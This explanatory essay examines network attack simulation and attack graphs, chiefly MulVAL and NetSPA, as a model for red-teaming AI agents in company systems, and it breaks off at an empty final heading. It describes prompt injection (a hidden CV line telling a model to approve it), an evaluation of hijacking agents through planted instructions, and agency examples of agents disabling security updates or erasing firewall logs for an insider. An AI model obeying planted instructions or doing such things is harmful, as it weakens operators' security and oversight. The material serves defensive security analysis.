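# Simulated network attacks as a model for red-teaming AI agents in company systems

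## Network models, simulated attacks, AI agents and red-teaming

Attack simulation is a method of finding weak points in a computer network. Administrators describe what the network contains and use that description, instead of the real machines, to work out how far an intruder could get. Many companies now also run AI agents inside their networks. These are language models that search files, query databases and send messages for their users. Organisations look for weak points in these agents by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's consent. An agent can expose confidential data even when nobody has broken in. For example, an employee might ask the company's assistant about salaries, and the assistant might answer from a spreadsheet that the employee's own account cannot open.

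An assistant can expose restricted files if the person who builds it connects it to the file store with a personal login. Microsoft warns in its documentation for Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, that the agent then uses the maker's credentials whoever is asking, so a user might retrieve information that only the maker's account may see. Microsoft (2026), in a February post on ten common misconfigurations, adds that every user of such an agent inherits the maker's permissions. According to the post, tools in Copilot Studio use each user's own credentials by default, but it also attributes the problem to "certain tools" that default to the maker's. Administrators can forbid makers' credentials altogether, but an agent that runs overnight on a schedule then fails because no user is present to sign in.

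### Identities, credentials and effective permissions

An *identity* is a human or machine account under which a system authorises actions. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as an identity. A *permission* allows an identity to take a particular action on a particular resource, such as reading a folder or approving a payment.

An identity's *effective permissions* are everything it can do, whether directly or through other identities and systems it can use. The employee in the example has no permission on the salary spreadsheet, but their effective permissions include reading it because the assistant will fetch it for them. Someone who checked only the spreadsheet's access list would wrongly conclude that the employee cannot read it.

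Agents widen the gap between listed and effective permissions, because one agent often connects to many systems. In July guidance on least privilege (granting no more access than a task needs), Microsoft (2026) describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk to the person who approves it, but together they let the agent combine data across the four systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Microsoft therefore advises companies to analyse permissions together, since several individually reasonable roles can allow a chain of actions with serious effects.

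It is often unclear whose identity an agent acts under. It may use its own account, the user's, or a mix of both. Microsoft notes that if a company has not settled this beforehand, its logs may record which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call. Standards work on the question is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper drafted for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is still collecting comments on the project.

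### Network models and attack graphs

A *software flaw* is an error in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owner did not intend. A *network model* is a description of machines, connections, software flaws, accounts and permissions, used in place of the live network. *Attack simulation* uses such a model to work out what an attacker could reach from a given starting point. It usually produces an *attack graph*, a diagram of attack steps in which each step's result can be a precondition of the next. An *attack path* is one route through the graph from the attacker's starting point to a target.

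InformIT's book chapter *Proactive Intrusion Prevention and Response via Attack Graphs* gives a small example. A company's firewall lets outside web traffic through to the web server and blocks everything else. Behind the firewall are a mail server and a file server, both for internal use. An outsider cannot contact the mail server, but can use the permitted web traffic to exploit a flaw in the web server. Whoever controls the web server can then exploit the mail server's flaws from inside the network. The attack path therefore has two steps, and control of the web server is the result of the first and the precondition of the second. Repairing the web server's one exposed flaw closes the path. The file server does not appear in the graph because no route to the mail server passes through it.

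No one could trace all such routes by eye on a real network. *System and method for risk detection and analysis in a computer network*, a patent by Cohen, Meiseles and Reshef that the security company Skybox later acquired, describes how a program can do it. The program lists every state an attacker might reach, such as full control of the web server, and the condition for reaching each one. It starts from what the attacker already holds and tests the condition for each state not yet reached. When a condition holds, the program draws arrows to the new state from the states that made it possible. Each new state may satisfy further conditions, so the program repeats the tests until a pass adds nothing.

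A step in such a graph can exploit a flaw, but Cohen and colleagues also count legitimate actions, such as a successful login to a host. A condition can be that the attacker knows a management password. This matters for agents because they may do damage through a series of actions that the system permits. Among later programs that use the idea, MulVAL derives attack paths from logical rules, and BloodHound maps chains of permissions between accounts.

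The method in the InformIT chapter treats a flaw as exploitable even if nobody has published working code to exploit it, so its graph may include paths that no attacker could follow. The graph also cannot show any path that involves a machine or permission missing from the model. According to the chapter, the graph is only as complete as the input model, and a more faithful model is also more complicated.

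### Scanning, simulation, live exercises and penetration tests

People often run together four activities that differ in what they touch and what they can find.

*Vulnerability scanning* identifies the software and version on each machine, checks them against a database of known flaws, and reports any matches, along with missing patches and some faulty settings. Scanning is fast, but NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* warns that it produces many false alarms. More fundamentally, scanners find flaws in isolation. Several low-risk flaws can combine into a high risk, so a scanner that rates each of them low may leave the assessor "falsely confident", in NIST's phrase.

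*Attack simulation* computes how the scanner's findings could be combined in an attack. Because it runs on a model of the network, it can't damage the real one, and an administrator can change the model to see what a new firewall rule would do before installing it. Cohen and colleagues proposed it because staff assessed networks by hand a few times a year, and a change to the network could make an assessment obsolete within a day.

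A *live attack exercise* runs harmless versions of attack steps on the real network to see whether the defences stop or detect them. Security vendors sell products for this as "breach and attack simulation". The word "simulation" can mislead, because these products act on live systems and need not contain a network model. *Adversary Emulation*, a glossary page by the vendor Ridge Security, describes them as automated tests of threats such as data theft and lateral movement (an intruder's progress from one machine to the next). The products can show that an alarm doesn't work, which an attack graph can show only if somebody has already put the broken alarm into the model.

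In *penetration testing*, skilled people attack the real system, often with the tools that criminals use. Like attack simulation, it looks for combinations of flaws, but the testers exploit each flaw to confirm that it is real. They can also try things no database lists, such as telephoning the help desk and posing as an employee who needs a password reset. NIST cautions that the work is labour-intensive and may damage the systems under test, a risk that experienced testers can reduce but never remove. A successful test proves that an attack path exists, but a failed test does not prove that there is none, because the testers may have run out of time.

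### How an AI agent works

An *AI agent* is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, choosing its steps as it goes. A *tool* is a function it can call, such as searching mail, querying a database or running code. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it, updates the state and repeats until the task is complete, the budget runs out or the model refuses.

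Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarize a customer's complaints. The model writes a text request for a mail search. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search with a credential and adds the results to the model's input. The model may then request the customer's account record, and after a few rounds it writes the summary. The model produces only text, while the surrounding software holds the credentials and carries out the actions. For that reason, Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted source of code whose output other software must check before anything runs.

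This arrangement is vulnerable because instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text. *Prompt injection* means planting instructions in what a model reads so that it acts for someone other than its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. Without any access to the recruiter's system, a candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

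The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent defense, because a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far and has no built-in boundary between what its operator wrote and what a stranger wrote. Training a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

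### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

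A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy blamed the fact that the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when it was written but became wrong when the staff granted the licence, and to notice this someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The staff tried adding a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would then have had no reference to give the compiler.

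An agent resembles the compiler in that it works for a user, often with authority the user lacks, and a new tool can make a harmless habit dangerous. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused model could do. In his view, they should assume that an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He favours a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the access one would give a stranger. The rule is simple, but it is awkward for any company that wants its agent to read customers' mail and update their accounts in the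 same task.

### Testing the model and testing the system

Testers red-team a model alone by sending it text and judging its replies, but when they red-team an agent in a company, they also test its tools, its credentials, the permissions behind them and any checks in between. The same model can be harmless with a search tool for public documents and dangerous with access to payroll, and its written answers would not show the difference. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, says that analysing single components is insufficient because security risks often come from the way components interact.

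Many published tests fall between the two, with a real model in invented surroundings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported an early one in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated settings that include an office and a bank. They gave an agent an ordinary task and planted instructions for a harmful one in the data it would encounter. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a stated test that achieve the attacker's goal. In the simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest of the new attacks they developed against that particular model succeeded 81% of the time. In another trial, they repeated each of five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

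The model dates from October 2024, so the percentages themselves are of historical interest only, but they show how much an attack success rate depends on the effort and number of tries behind it. A low rate against old attacks is weak evidence of safety. Such a test can establish that planted text diverts the model, but its mailboxes, bank accounts and permissions are made up rather than the company's own. To test the real permissions, testers have to work on the real system or on a close copy in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a program's actions away from real systems.

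### Reach and behaviour

Red-teamers therefore need to find out what any agent in a company's systems can reach and what it will do with that access.

An agent's reach depends on its identities, credentials, permissions and tools, and an administrator can study much of it without running the agent. The agent's behaviour depends on the model, its instructions and the text it reads. Studying that behaviour requires running the agent many times, because the same request can produce different actions.

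The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make a similar distinction between "privilege risks" and "behaviour risks". A calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking, is a privilege risk. An agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts is a behaviour risk. The distinction is not always clear. One of the agencies' examples of a behaviour risk is an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Either narrower write access or a model that refused to clean up the logs would have protected them.

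## How MulVAL computes attack paths from a network model

The techniques for studying an agent's reach without running the agent come from earlier work on human intruders. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a program of the same name, short for "multihost, multistage vulnerability analysis", that takes a network model and derives everything an attacker could gain from a given starting point. The program's workings are unusually easy to follow because it is open source and other researchers have extended it several times.

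### Graphs of whole network states

Cynthia Phillips and Laura Swiler built an early program for generating attack graphs in 1998. The patent *Method and tool for network vulnerability analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 2006) describes a graph in which each node is a possible state of the attack and each arrow is one action by the attacker or an unwitting helper. Each arrow is weighted by effort, time or chance of success, so a program can search for the attacker's easiest route. Oleg Sheyner and colleagues later generated such graphs with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can enter and looks for forbidden ones.

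In both tools, each node describes the state of the whole network, and there are far too many possible states. Suppose an attacker can take over any of ten machines in any order. Each machine is either taken or not, so the network has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, and the attacker can take all ten machines in 3,628,800 different orders. Adding an eleventh machine doubles the number of states.

The growth was just as bad in practice. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols and Modern IT Networks* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) reports that Sheyner's program took two hours on a network of five machines and eight exploits and produced a graph with 68,364 arrows. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried the program on ten machines with five flaws each and got a graph with ten million arrows. Cohen and colleagues,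 who were patenting a competing method, called Swiler's algorithm impractical for networks with many machines.

Each node in a MulVAL graph holds a single statement, such as "the attacker controls the web server", so ten machines need only ten nodes of this kind. In the 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues call this a *logical attack graph* and say it shows why an attack can happen, while a state-based graph shows how. Its arrows connect each statement to the settings and earlier attacker gains that make it true, so an administrator can follow them to the setting that needs changing.

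### Facts and interaction rules

MulVAL's network model is a list of *facts*, written in a logic language called Datalog. The facts come from several places.

| Kind of fact | Example | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw on a machine | The web server's web program has a certain known flaw | A scanner on each machine |
| Effect of a flaw | An attacker can exploit it from another machine and gain the program's privileges | ICAT, a flaw database run by NIST |
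| Machine settings | The web program listens on port 80 and runs under its own account | The same scanner |
| Permitted connections | The internet may send web traffic to the web server | A firewall management tool |
| Accounts and data | The project plan is in the workstation's home directory | The administrator, by hand |
| Policy | Anyone may read the web pages | The administrator, by hand |

An *interaction rule* states what follows when certain conditions hold. With the names simplified, the rule for moving from one machine to the next is:

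`canContact(Attacker, B, Service)` if `controls(Attacker, A)` and `allows(A, B, Service)`

The capitalised words are variables. If an attacker controls any machine A, and the network allows A to contact a service on machine B, the attacker can contact that service. Under another rule, if the program behind the service has a flaw that outsiders can exploit to run code, an attacker who can contact the service can run any code on B with the program's privileges. In this literature, a *privilege* is whatever an attacker has gained, such as control of an account or access to a file.

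MulVAL had 24 rules in 2005. The rules cover kinds of vulnerability rather than individual ones, so a newly reported vulnerability can usually be added as a fact without writing a new rule.

Some MulVAL rules don't depend on a software flaw. Under these rules, an attacker who controls an account can read and change its files, and one who can change files in another account's directory gains control of that account. The second rule assumes that the account's owner will eventually run a program the attacker has altered. The owner may never do so, but MulVAL treats the step as certain. This is sensible for finding weak points, but it doesn't account for how likely the step is. The same problem arises with an AI agent, which may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next.

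MulVAL simulates an attack by matching the rules against the facts. Each conclusion may satisfy the conditions of other rules, so the program continues until it can draw no new conclusions, as in the method of Cohen and colleagues. MulVAL runs on XSB, a logic-programming system that stores each conclusion so it never has to work it out twice.

A second phase compares every derived access to data with the policy and reports any that the policy does not allow. Even without a policy, an administrator can read the first phase's output, which lists who can reach what. That list is an attempt to compute effective permissions for the accounts and machines in the model.

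### The three-machine example

Ou and colleagues illustrate the method with an example network of a web server, a file server and a workstation. One firewall stands between the internet and the web server, and a second separates the web server from the other two machines. The file server stores the web pages, which the web server fetches through the second firewall. It also stores the programs that people run on the workstation, so that administrators need to update only one copy. The workstation holds a confidential project plan.

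The scanner reports two flaws, one in the web server's web program and one in the file server's file-sharing service. MulVAL then derives the following chain:

1. The attacker can contact the web server, because the first firewall lets web traffic in.
2. The attacker controls the web server, because the web program is flawed.
3. The attacker can contact the file server, because the second firewall lets the web server through.
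4. The attacker controls the file server, because its file-sharing service is flawed.
5. The attacker can alter the workstation's programs, because they are on the file server.
6. The attacker controls the workstation, because someone there will run an altered program.
7. The attacker can read the project plan, which the policy forbids.

In the 2006 paper, the file server has a second weakness. Its sharing settings let the web server write to the directory that holds the workstation's programs, so an attacker who controls the web server can go straight from step 3 to step 5. In the graph, the statement "the attacker can alter the programs" therefore has two separate reasons. Either is enough, provided all its conditions hold.

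An administrator can see from this structure that the best repair is to patch the web server, because that removes step 2, on which both routes depend. Patching the file server removes step 4 but leaves the route through the sharing settings, and correcting the settings leaves the route through the file server's flaw. With only the scan, an administrator with time for one patch might easily have chosen the file server, because ICAT classes both servers' flaws as remotely exploitable and leading to a gain in privileges.

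Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel proposed a more thorough fix for their version of the network, which was to move the web pages onto the web server and then block all traffic from the web server's zone to the inner one. Without the move, the block would take the website down because the web server would lose access to its pages. They ran MulVAL again on the changed model and found no remaining violation.

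MulVAL also analyzed part of a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four flaws on the workstations. An outsider could exploit one of them, in a library for displaying images. The other three were in the core of the operating system, and only someone already on the machine could use them. MulVAL traced the policy violation to the image library alone, so the administrators patched it and could leave the other three unpatched. Fixing those would have required restarting machines that normally ran for months. This advice depends on an input entered by hand, which stated that the only malicious party was outside. If a workstation user had been malicious, the rule for local flaws would have applied to the other three.

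### Why an attacker never loses a privilege

MulVAL is fast largely because its creators assume that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained. Paul Ammann and colleagues had already used this assumption, called *monotonicity*, to speed up attack graphs in 2002. A statement remains true once MulVAL has derived it, so the program never has to check whether a later step undid an earlier one. The order in which an attacker takes two unrelated machines also makes no difference. With n possible privileges, MulVAL has at most n to derive, whereas a state-based graph may need 2^n nodes.

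Real attackers can lose privileges. An exploit may crash the service it came through, or an administrator may notice the intruder and reset a password. If one step destroys something the next step needs, MulVAL will still report the path, although nobody could follow it. Assuming that attackers keep their privileges therefore tends to add false paths, which is safer for a defender than missing real ones, but each false path takes up somebody's time. Ou and colleagues argue that this drawback is small. They write that almost every attack results from how someone configured the network, and that one can find the cause without modelling how the attack unfolds from moment to moment.

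For a network of N machines, MulVAL provably needs at most on the order of N² derivation steps. The set of rules is fixed, so the work depends on how many ways the program can fill in each rule's variables. The rule for moving between machines requires the most work because its conditions involve two machines, which can be chosen in N × N ways. A thousand machines give a million pairs. Each derivation step adds one node for the rule and a limited number of statements and arrows, so the graph's size also grows no faster than N².

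Building the graph takes time on the order of N² log N, because the program looks up each statement in a table that grows with the network. This bound depends on the rules, so adding new kinds of step could raise it. For example, a rule with three machines in its conditions could raise the number of steps to the order of N³.

The measurements roughly agree with the theory. The 2005 program took 3.85 seconds to analyse 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000, so doubling the network roughly quadrupled the time. In the hardest of the 2006 tests, every machine could contact every other, and the time to generate the graph grew somewhat faster than the square of the number of machines. At 1,000 machines, that test used nearly all of the computer's one gigabyte of memory.

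Even a small graph can contain a vast number of paths. The 2005 program could only print each attack path separately, and on a real network of 20 machines the number of paths became enormous. The 2006 program draws one graph in which paths share their common steps.

### NetSPA on working networks

MulVAL's own trial covered a handful of machine types on one network. In *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005) tested a similar program on three networks. They had developed the program, NetSPA (Network Security Planning Architecture), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Administrators allowed the tests only under certain conditions. An intruder could use an attack graph to plan an attack, so the researchers had to produce it on site, preferably on a computer with no network connection. Administrators also had little time to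 enter data and wanted results within minutes on ordinary hardware.

NetSPA imports most of its model from scanner results, flaw databases and firewall configuration files. From the firewall rules, it computes which machines can contact which. Lippmann and colleagues argue that scanning cannot replace this computation, because a firewall may admit traffic only from certain addresses, and a scanner at any other address would not detect the opening. Computing these connections often took longer than building the attack graph.

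NetSPA counts a flaw as exploitable if an attacker can contact the flawed machine in the way the flaw requires, whatever skill or tools the attack would take. The justification given for this worst-case assumption is a Symantec report on early 2004, which found that when someone wrote code to exploit a newly announced flaw, it appeared after six days on average.

The program then turns the graph into advice. An administrator gives each machine a value, and NetSPA computes what share of the total an attacker could capture:

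captured share = 100 × (value of machines the attacker can compromise) ÷ (value of all machines)

In a network of 50 desktops worth 100 points each and a file server worth 5,000, an attacker who can compromise only the file server captures 50% of the total. NetSPA tests patches on the graph and ranks them by how much each reduces the share an attacker can capture. It also tests patching machines in groups. If two machines behind the firewall are both exposed, patching only one achieves little because the attacker will use the other.

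The three trial networks, one at a military site and two at Lincoln Laboratory, ranged from 200 to 3,400 computers. Scanners typically found flaws on hundreds of machines. On the networks where the researchers could also read the firewall rules, NetSPA usually narrowed these to fewer than ten "stepping-stone" machines through which an outsider could get further in. Staff examined these by hand and found incorrect firewall rules, unpatched servers, and nonexistent flaws that the scanner had reported. They then either closed the routes from outside or established that the network was already secure against outside attack.

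This is good evidence that the graphs saved administrators a great deal of work, but much weaker evidence that the graphs were correct, because Lippmann and colleagues do not report any attack on the three networks that would have confirmed the predicted paths or revealed missing ones. Their agreements with the sites also prevented them from publishing details. Sommestad and Sandström later tested MulVAL's usefulness empirically.

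The NetSPA team used simulated networks to study larger sizes. Analysing a fairly simple company network took half an hour with about 20,000 machines and about an hour and a half with just over 40,000. Complexity affected the analysis time more than size did. The simple network took around ten minutes with 10,000 machines, but a version of the same size with more open ports and 2,000 firewall rules instead of 50 took roughly three hours.

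Another invented network had 3,000 machines at three sites, and an outsider had to pass through seven machines to reach the farthest zone. NetSPA found the route in about an hour, and its first recommendation was to patch the two exposed servers where the route began. *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (2006) describes a new kind of graph that scales almost linearly with network size. Using this graph, the next version of NetSPA processed more than 50,000 simulated machines in under four minutes. It also helped uncover a previously unknown configuration error on a working network of over 250 machines.

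### Flaws that nobody has found yet

A scanner can report only known flaws, so a network that passes the analysis today may fail it when someone announces a new flaw. The worst-case assumption in the 2005 version of NetSPA does not solve this problem, since it concerns flaws that a scanner has already reported.

Ou and colleagues add hypothetical flaws to the model to test whether the security policy would still hold. MulVAL adds a flaw to each program in turn, runs the analysis and reports any policy violation. The administrator can also test flaws in any two programs at once. With 20 kinds of software, there are 20 single cases, 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines with that many kinds of software, checking the single cases took 12 seconds and checking the pairs took 273 seconds.

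In the three-machine example, the network looks equally secure whether the administrator only patches the web server or moves the pages and blocks the traffic between the zones. Supposing a new flaw in the web program reveals the difference. With only the patch, the flaw reopens the whole path to the project plan. With the pages moved and the traffic blocked, the flaw lets an attacker deface the website but not reach the file server.

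David C's advice to assume the worst about prompt injection has much the same form. Neither exercise requires estimating how likely the failure is.

### Commercial simulators

Companies have sold attack simulation for more than twenty years. Skybox Security, which acquired the patent by Cohen and colleagues, was among the first. According to CTech's *The fall of Skybox Security*, it started in 2002, raised more than $330 million and closed abruptly, selling its assets to a competitor, Tufin. Skybox Security's *Press releases* date the closure to 24 February 2025 and cite financial difficulties. Other products descend from academic tools. Stan and colleagues trace FireMon's software to NetSPA, and a product called Cauldron to Topological Vulnerability Analysis, the method in the InformIT chapter.

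Google offers attack simulation to its cloud customers through Security Command Center. The technology came from Foreseeti, a Swedish company founded by university researchers. Google Cloud says Google acquired the company in 2022. According to Houdoverdov and Parker's *Adoption Guide* (2026), the simulator runs millions of variations of an attack against a "digital twin", a model of the customer's cloud systems. Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* cautions that the simulated attack paths are possibilities and that a high score does not mean an attack is under way.

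Google Cloud argues in its marketing that products that rely on rules, unlike simulation, can find only dangerous combinations that somebody already knows about. This is a fair criticism of a product that checks for a list of whole combinations. It applies much less to MulVAL, because each of its rules describes a single step and MulVAL derives the combinations itself. It found the seven-step route to the project plan without anyone at Princeton writing a rule for the whole route. But both MulVAL and Google's simulator can combine only the steps that someone has described to them. Google acknowledges in its documentation that its simulation covers only certain types of finding and resource, and that support differs between cloud providers.

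### Complete inputs and a rule for every step

The first reason MulVAL can miss attack paths is that its input lacks facts. When Ou and colleagues tried their scanner on a worldwide network of test machines, they selected 47, logged in to 39 and installed the scanner on 33. After 15 minutes, 29 had sent results. An analysis at that point would have had no scan data for 18 of the 47 machines, and the graph would not have shown that anything was missing. On the network with seven hundred users, they left out hundreds of machines that the administrators did not manage. They recommend MulVAL only for networks of managed machines, where someone knows what is installed.

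Some facts are also hard to collect automatically. MulVAL's users enter accounts and the location of sensitive data by hand, and NetSPA's users describe how the parts of the network connect. The 2005 version of NetSPA could not read the settings of routers, which can block traffic much as firewalls do.

To find an attack path, MulVAL needs rules that connect the facts about a network, even when the list of facts is complete. It could reason about 169 of the 202 flaws then defined for Red Hat Linux, or 84%. The rest let an attacker read or alter some information without gaining control of a program. MulVAL had no rule for these because ICAT did not record which information was at risk. Ordinary features need rules as well. On Linux, the sudo program lets chosen users run commands under another account, and a careless setting might extend this to everyone. MulVAL would find the resulting path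 only if the scanner could read sudo's settings and someone had written a rule for what sudo does.

Lippmann and colleagues list similar gaps in NetSPA. It could not represent an attack on someone who visits a malicious website, or an attacker who changes the firewall's rules. It also did not handle well cases where an intruder obtains a password on one machine and later uses it on another. That last gap matters here because stolen credentials are a large part of what makes an agent's access dangerous.

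Stan and colleagues found that MulVAL's standard rules could not express attacks on network protocols, such as impersonating another machine on the local network, or attacks over Bluetooth and industrial control lines. They added facts for the physical layout of the network and for data in transit, and rules for what an attacker can do with each. They also wrote a program to collect the new facts, because existing scanners did not.

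MulVAL's original rules cover exploits, the spread of an intrusion and access across the network. They don't cover an AI assistant reading a salary spreadsheet for an employee who cannot open it, because nobody has exploited a flaw or taken over a machine. An administrator could add the assistant, its credential and the spreadsheet to the model as facts, but MulVAL would derive the leak only if someone also wrote a rule for what an assistant does with a request. A later extension, ATAG, adds rules for agents.

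## How well simulated attacks predict real ones

MulVAL can show an administrator that an attacker could take over a machine, but not how likely that is or how long it would take. Researchers have since added both to attack graphs, but very few have compared the predictions with what human attackers achieve. Two Swedish researchers did this for MulVAL and found that its predictions were worse than random guesses.

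### Adding probabilities to attack steps

Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, give each attack step a probability of success, assuming that all its preconditions hold. For software flaws, they base this probability on how complex the flaw is to exploit, as rated by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for rating how serious a flaw is. They assign a probability of 0.2 to high complexity, 0.6 to medium and 0.9 to low.

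In one of their examples, the internet can reach a company's web server, and only the web server can reach the database server. Each server has a flaw. An attacker who can reach the server has a 0.2 chance of exploiting the flaw on the web server and a 0.6 chance on the database server. An outside attacker must exploit both, so the chance of taking the database server is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The database flaw has a CVSS severity score of 8.5 out of 10, but its position in the network makes it much less urgent than that score suggests.

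Singhal and Ou then add employees' workstations, which can also contact the database server. An attacker can take over a workstation if an employee opens a malicious page in a browser with an easily exploited flaw (0.9). CVSS doesn't cover how careless employees are, so the administrator has to estimate it. The example uses 0.8 for the chance that an employee visits a malicious site, and 0.5 for the chance that they visit the company's own site after an attacker has taken it over.

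The table gives each machine's probability of compromise before and after four possible repairs. The figures are from Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, who developed the method of calculation. (The NIST report prints 0.74 where they have 0.72, but 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72.)

| Repair | Web server | Workstations | Database server |
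|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Patch the web server | 0 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Patch the database server | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Patch the workstations | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Block the workstations from the database server | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

An administrator who can't take the database server offline for a patch could get most of the benefit by changing a firewall rule, which lowers the server's risk from 0.47 to 0.12. Patching the web server, the machine most exposed to the internet, would barely help.

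### Why simple multiplication fails

Multiplying probabilities works along a single path. When several paths lead to the same target, their probabilities often can't be combined as if they were independent, because the paths share steps. In the example above, an attacker who controls the web server can reach the database server directly or infect the workstations, which provide another route to it.

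Homer and colleagues show how large the error can be. Suppose an attacker must first succeed at one exploit, with probability 0.5. After that, any one of five further exploits will reach the target, and each also has probability 0.5. The correct calculation counts the shared step once:

0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48

Treating the five routes as independent paths, each with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives a very different answer:

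1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ = 0.76

This can't be right, because every route depends on the same first step, which fails half the time. The faulty method in effect gives the attacker five separate attempts at that step. Homer and colleagues avoid this by finding the shared steps, calculating the result separately for the cases where each one succeeds or fails, and weighting those results by the probability of each case. They also have to prevent loops from raising a machine's probability of compromise, because an attacker who moves from one machine to another and back has gained nothing.

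Some dependence doesn't appear in the graph. Suppose an attack requires exploiting the same flaw on two machines, with a 0.6 chance of success on each. The chance of exploiting both should be close to 0.6, rather than the 0.36 that multiplying gives, because someone who has exploited the flaw once will almost certainly manage it again. Two AI agents built on the same model may pose the same problem, since a planted instruction that works on one could well work on the other.

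Homer and colleagues tested their method for estimating the probability of compromise on a department's network at Kansas State University. One server had 67 flaws, 62 of them in the Firefox browser, and another had four. The method gave the two servers similar probabilities of compromise, 0.99 and 0.89. The system administrator objected that an attacker who lacks the skill to exploit one program gains little from finding more flaws in it. After the researchers grouped flaws by program, the probabilities became 0.98 and 0.73.

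The administrator agreed that the difference now looked more sensible, but still didn't patch the servers. Most of the flaws were in programs such as browsers. The researchers had assumed a probability of 0.8 that someone would open these programs, but people rarely do so on a server.

Homer and colleagues concede that accurate probabilities for individual exploits are virtually impossible to obtain. The 0.47 in the table is therefore more useful for comparing repairs than for predicting attacks, and even the comparison depends on the estimated probabilities. It doesn't mean that attackers would succeed against 47 in every 100 such networks.

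### Simulating how long an attack takes

A fixed probability also doesn't account for time. An employee is much more likely to click on a malicious link at some point in a year than on a given day. Some simulators therefore give each step a *time to compromise*, the time an attacker needs to complete it. This time varies with skill and luck, so it is represented by a probability distribution instead of a single number.

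securiCAD, a commercial tool from Foreseeti, the company Google bought in 2022, works this way with a fixed library of attack steps. The Meta Attack Language (MAL), which Johnson, Lagerström and Ekstedt (2018) introduced in *A Meta Language for Threat Modeling and Attack Simulations*, lets researchers write a separate library for each kind of system. A MAL library lists types of asset, such as machines, accounts and data, along with the attack steps possible against each and the defences that block them. One library, coreLang, describes ordinary company networks, and another describes Amazon's cloud.

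The two main kinds of attack step in MAL are "or" steps, which need only one of the steps leading to them, and "and" steps, which need all of them. *System Attack Modeling Techniques Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021) gives the total time for an "or" step as the time of the quickest step leading to it plus the step's own time. An "and" step has to wait for the slowest step leading to it.

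Suppose an attacker can get to a file server either by exploiting the web server or by stealing an employee's password. In one run, the simulator might draw six days for the web server, two days for the password and three days for the file server itself. Stealing the password is faster, so the attacker takes the file server after 2 + 3 = 5 days. If the attack needed both the web server and the password, it would take 6 + 3 = 9 days. The next run uses new draws and may give a different answer. If the attacker takes the file server within a month in 700 of 1,000 runs, the estimated probability of losing it within a month is 70%.

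Repeated runs also account for steps that several attack paths share, because the simulator draws once per run for each shared step and uses that result in every path through it. But the method misses the correlation between two machines with the same flaw unless someone links their draws.

In *Empirical evaluation of a threat modeling language as a cybersecurity assessment tool*, Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues (2024) tried to prove coreLang wrong by comparing its simulations with the judgements of security experts and with random guesses. The comparison also used data from penetration-testing training, according to KTH's project page, *coreLang validation*. The simulations did better than the experts on average, though some experts beat them on particular questions, and both did much better than guessing. This is good evidence that coreLang contains sensible rules. Predicting which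 machines an intruder will take over on a whole network is harder, partly because the model of the network may be wrong.

### A two-day attack on eight organisations

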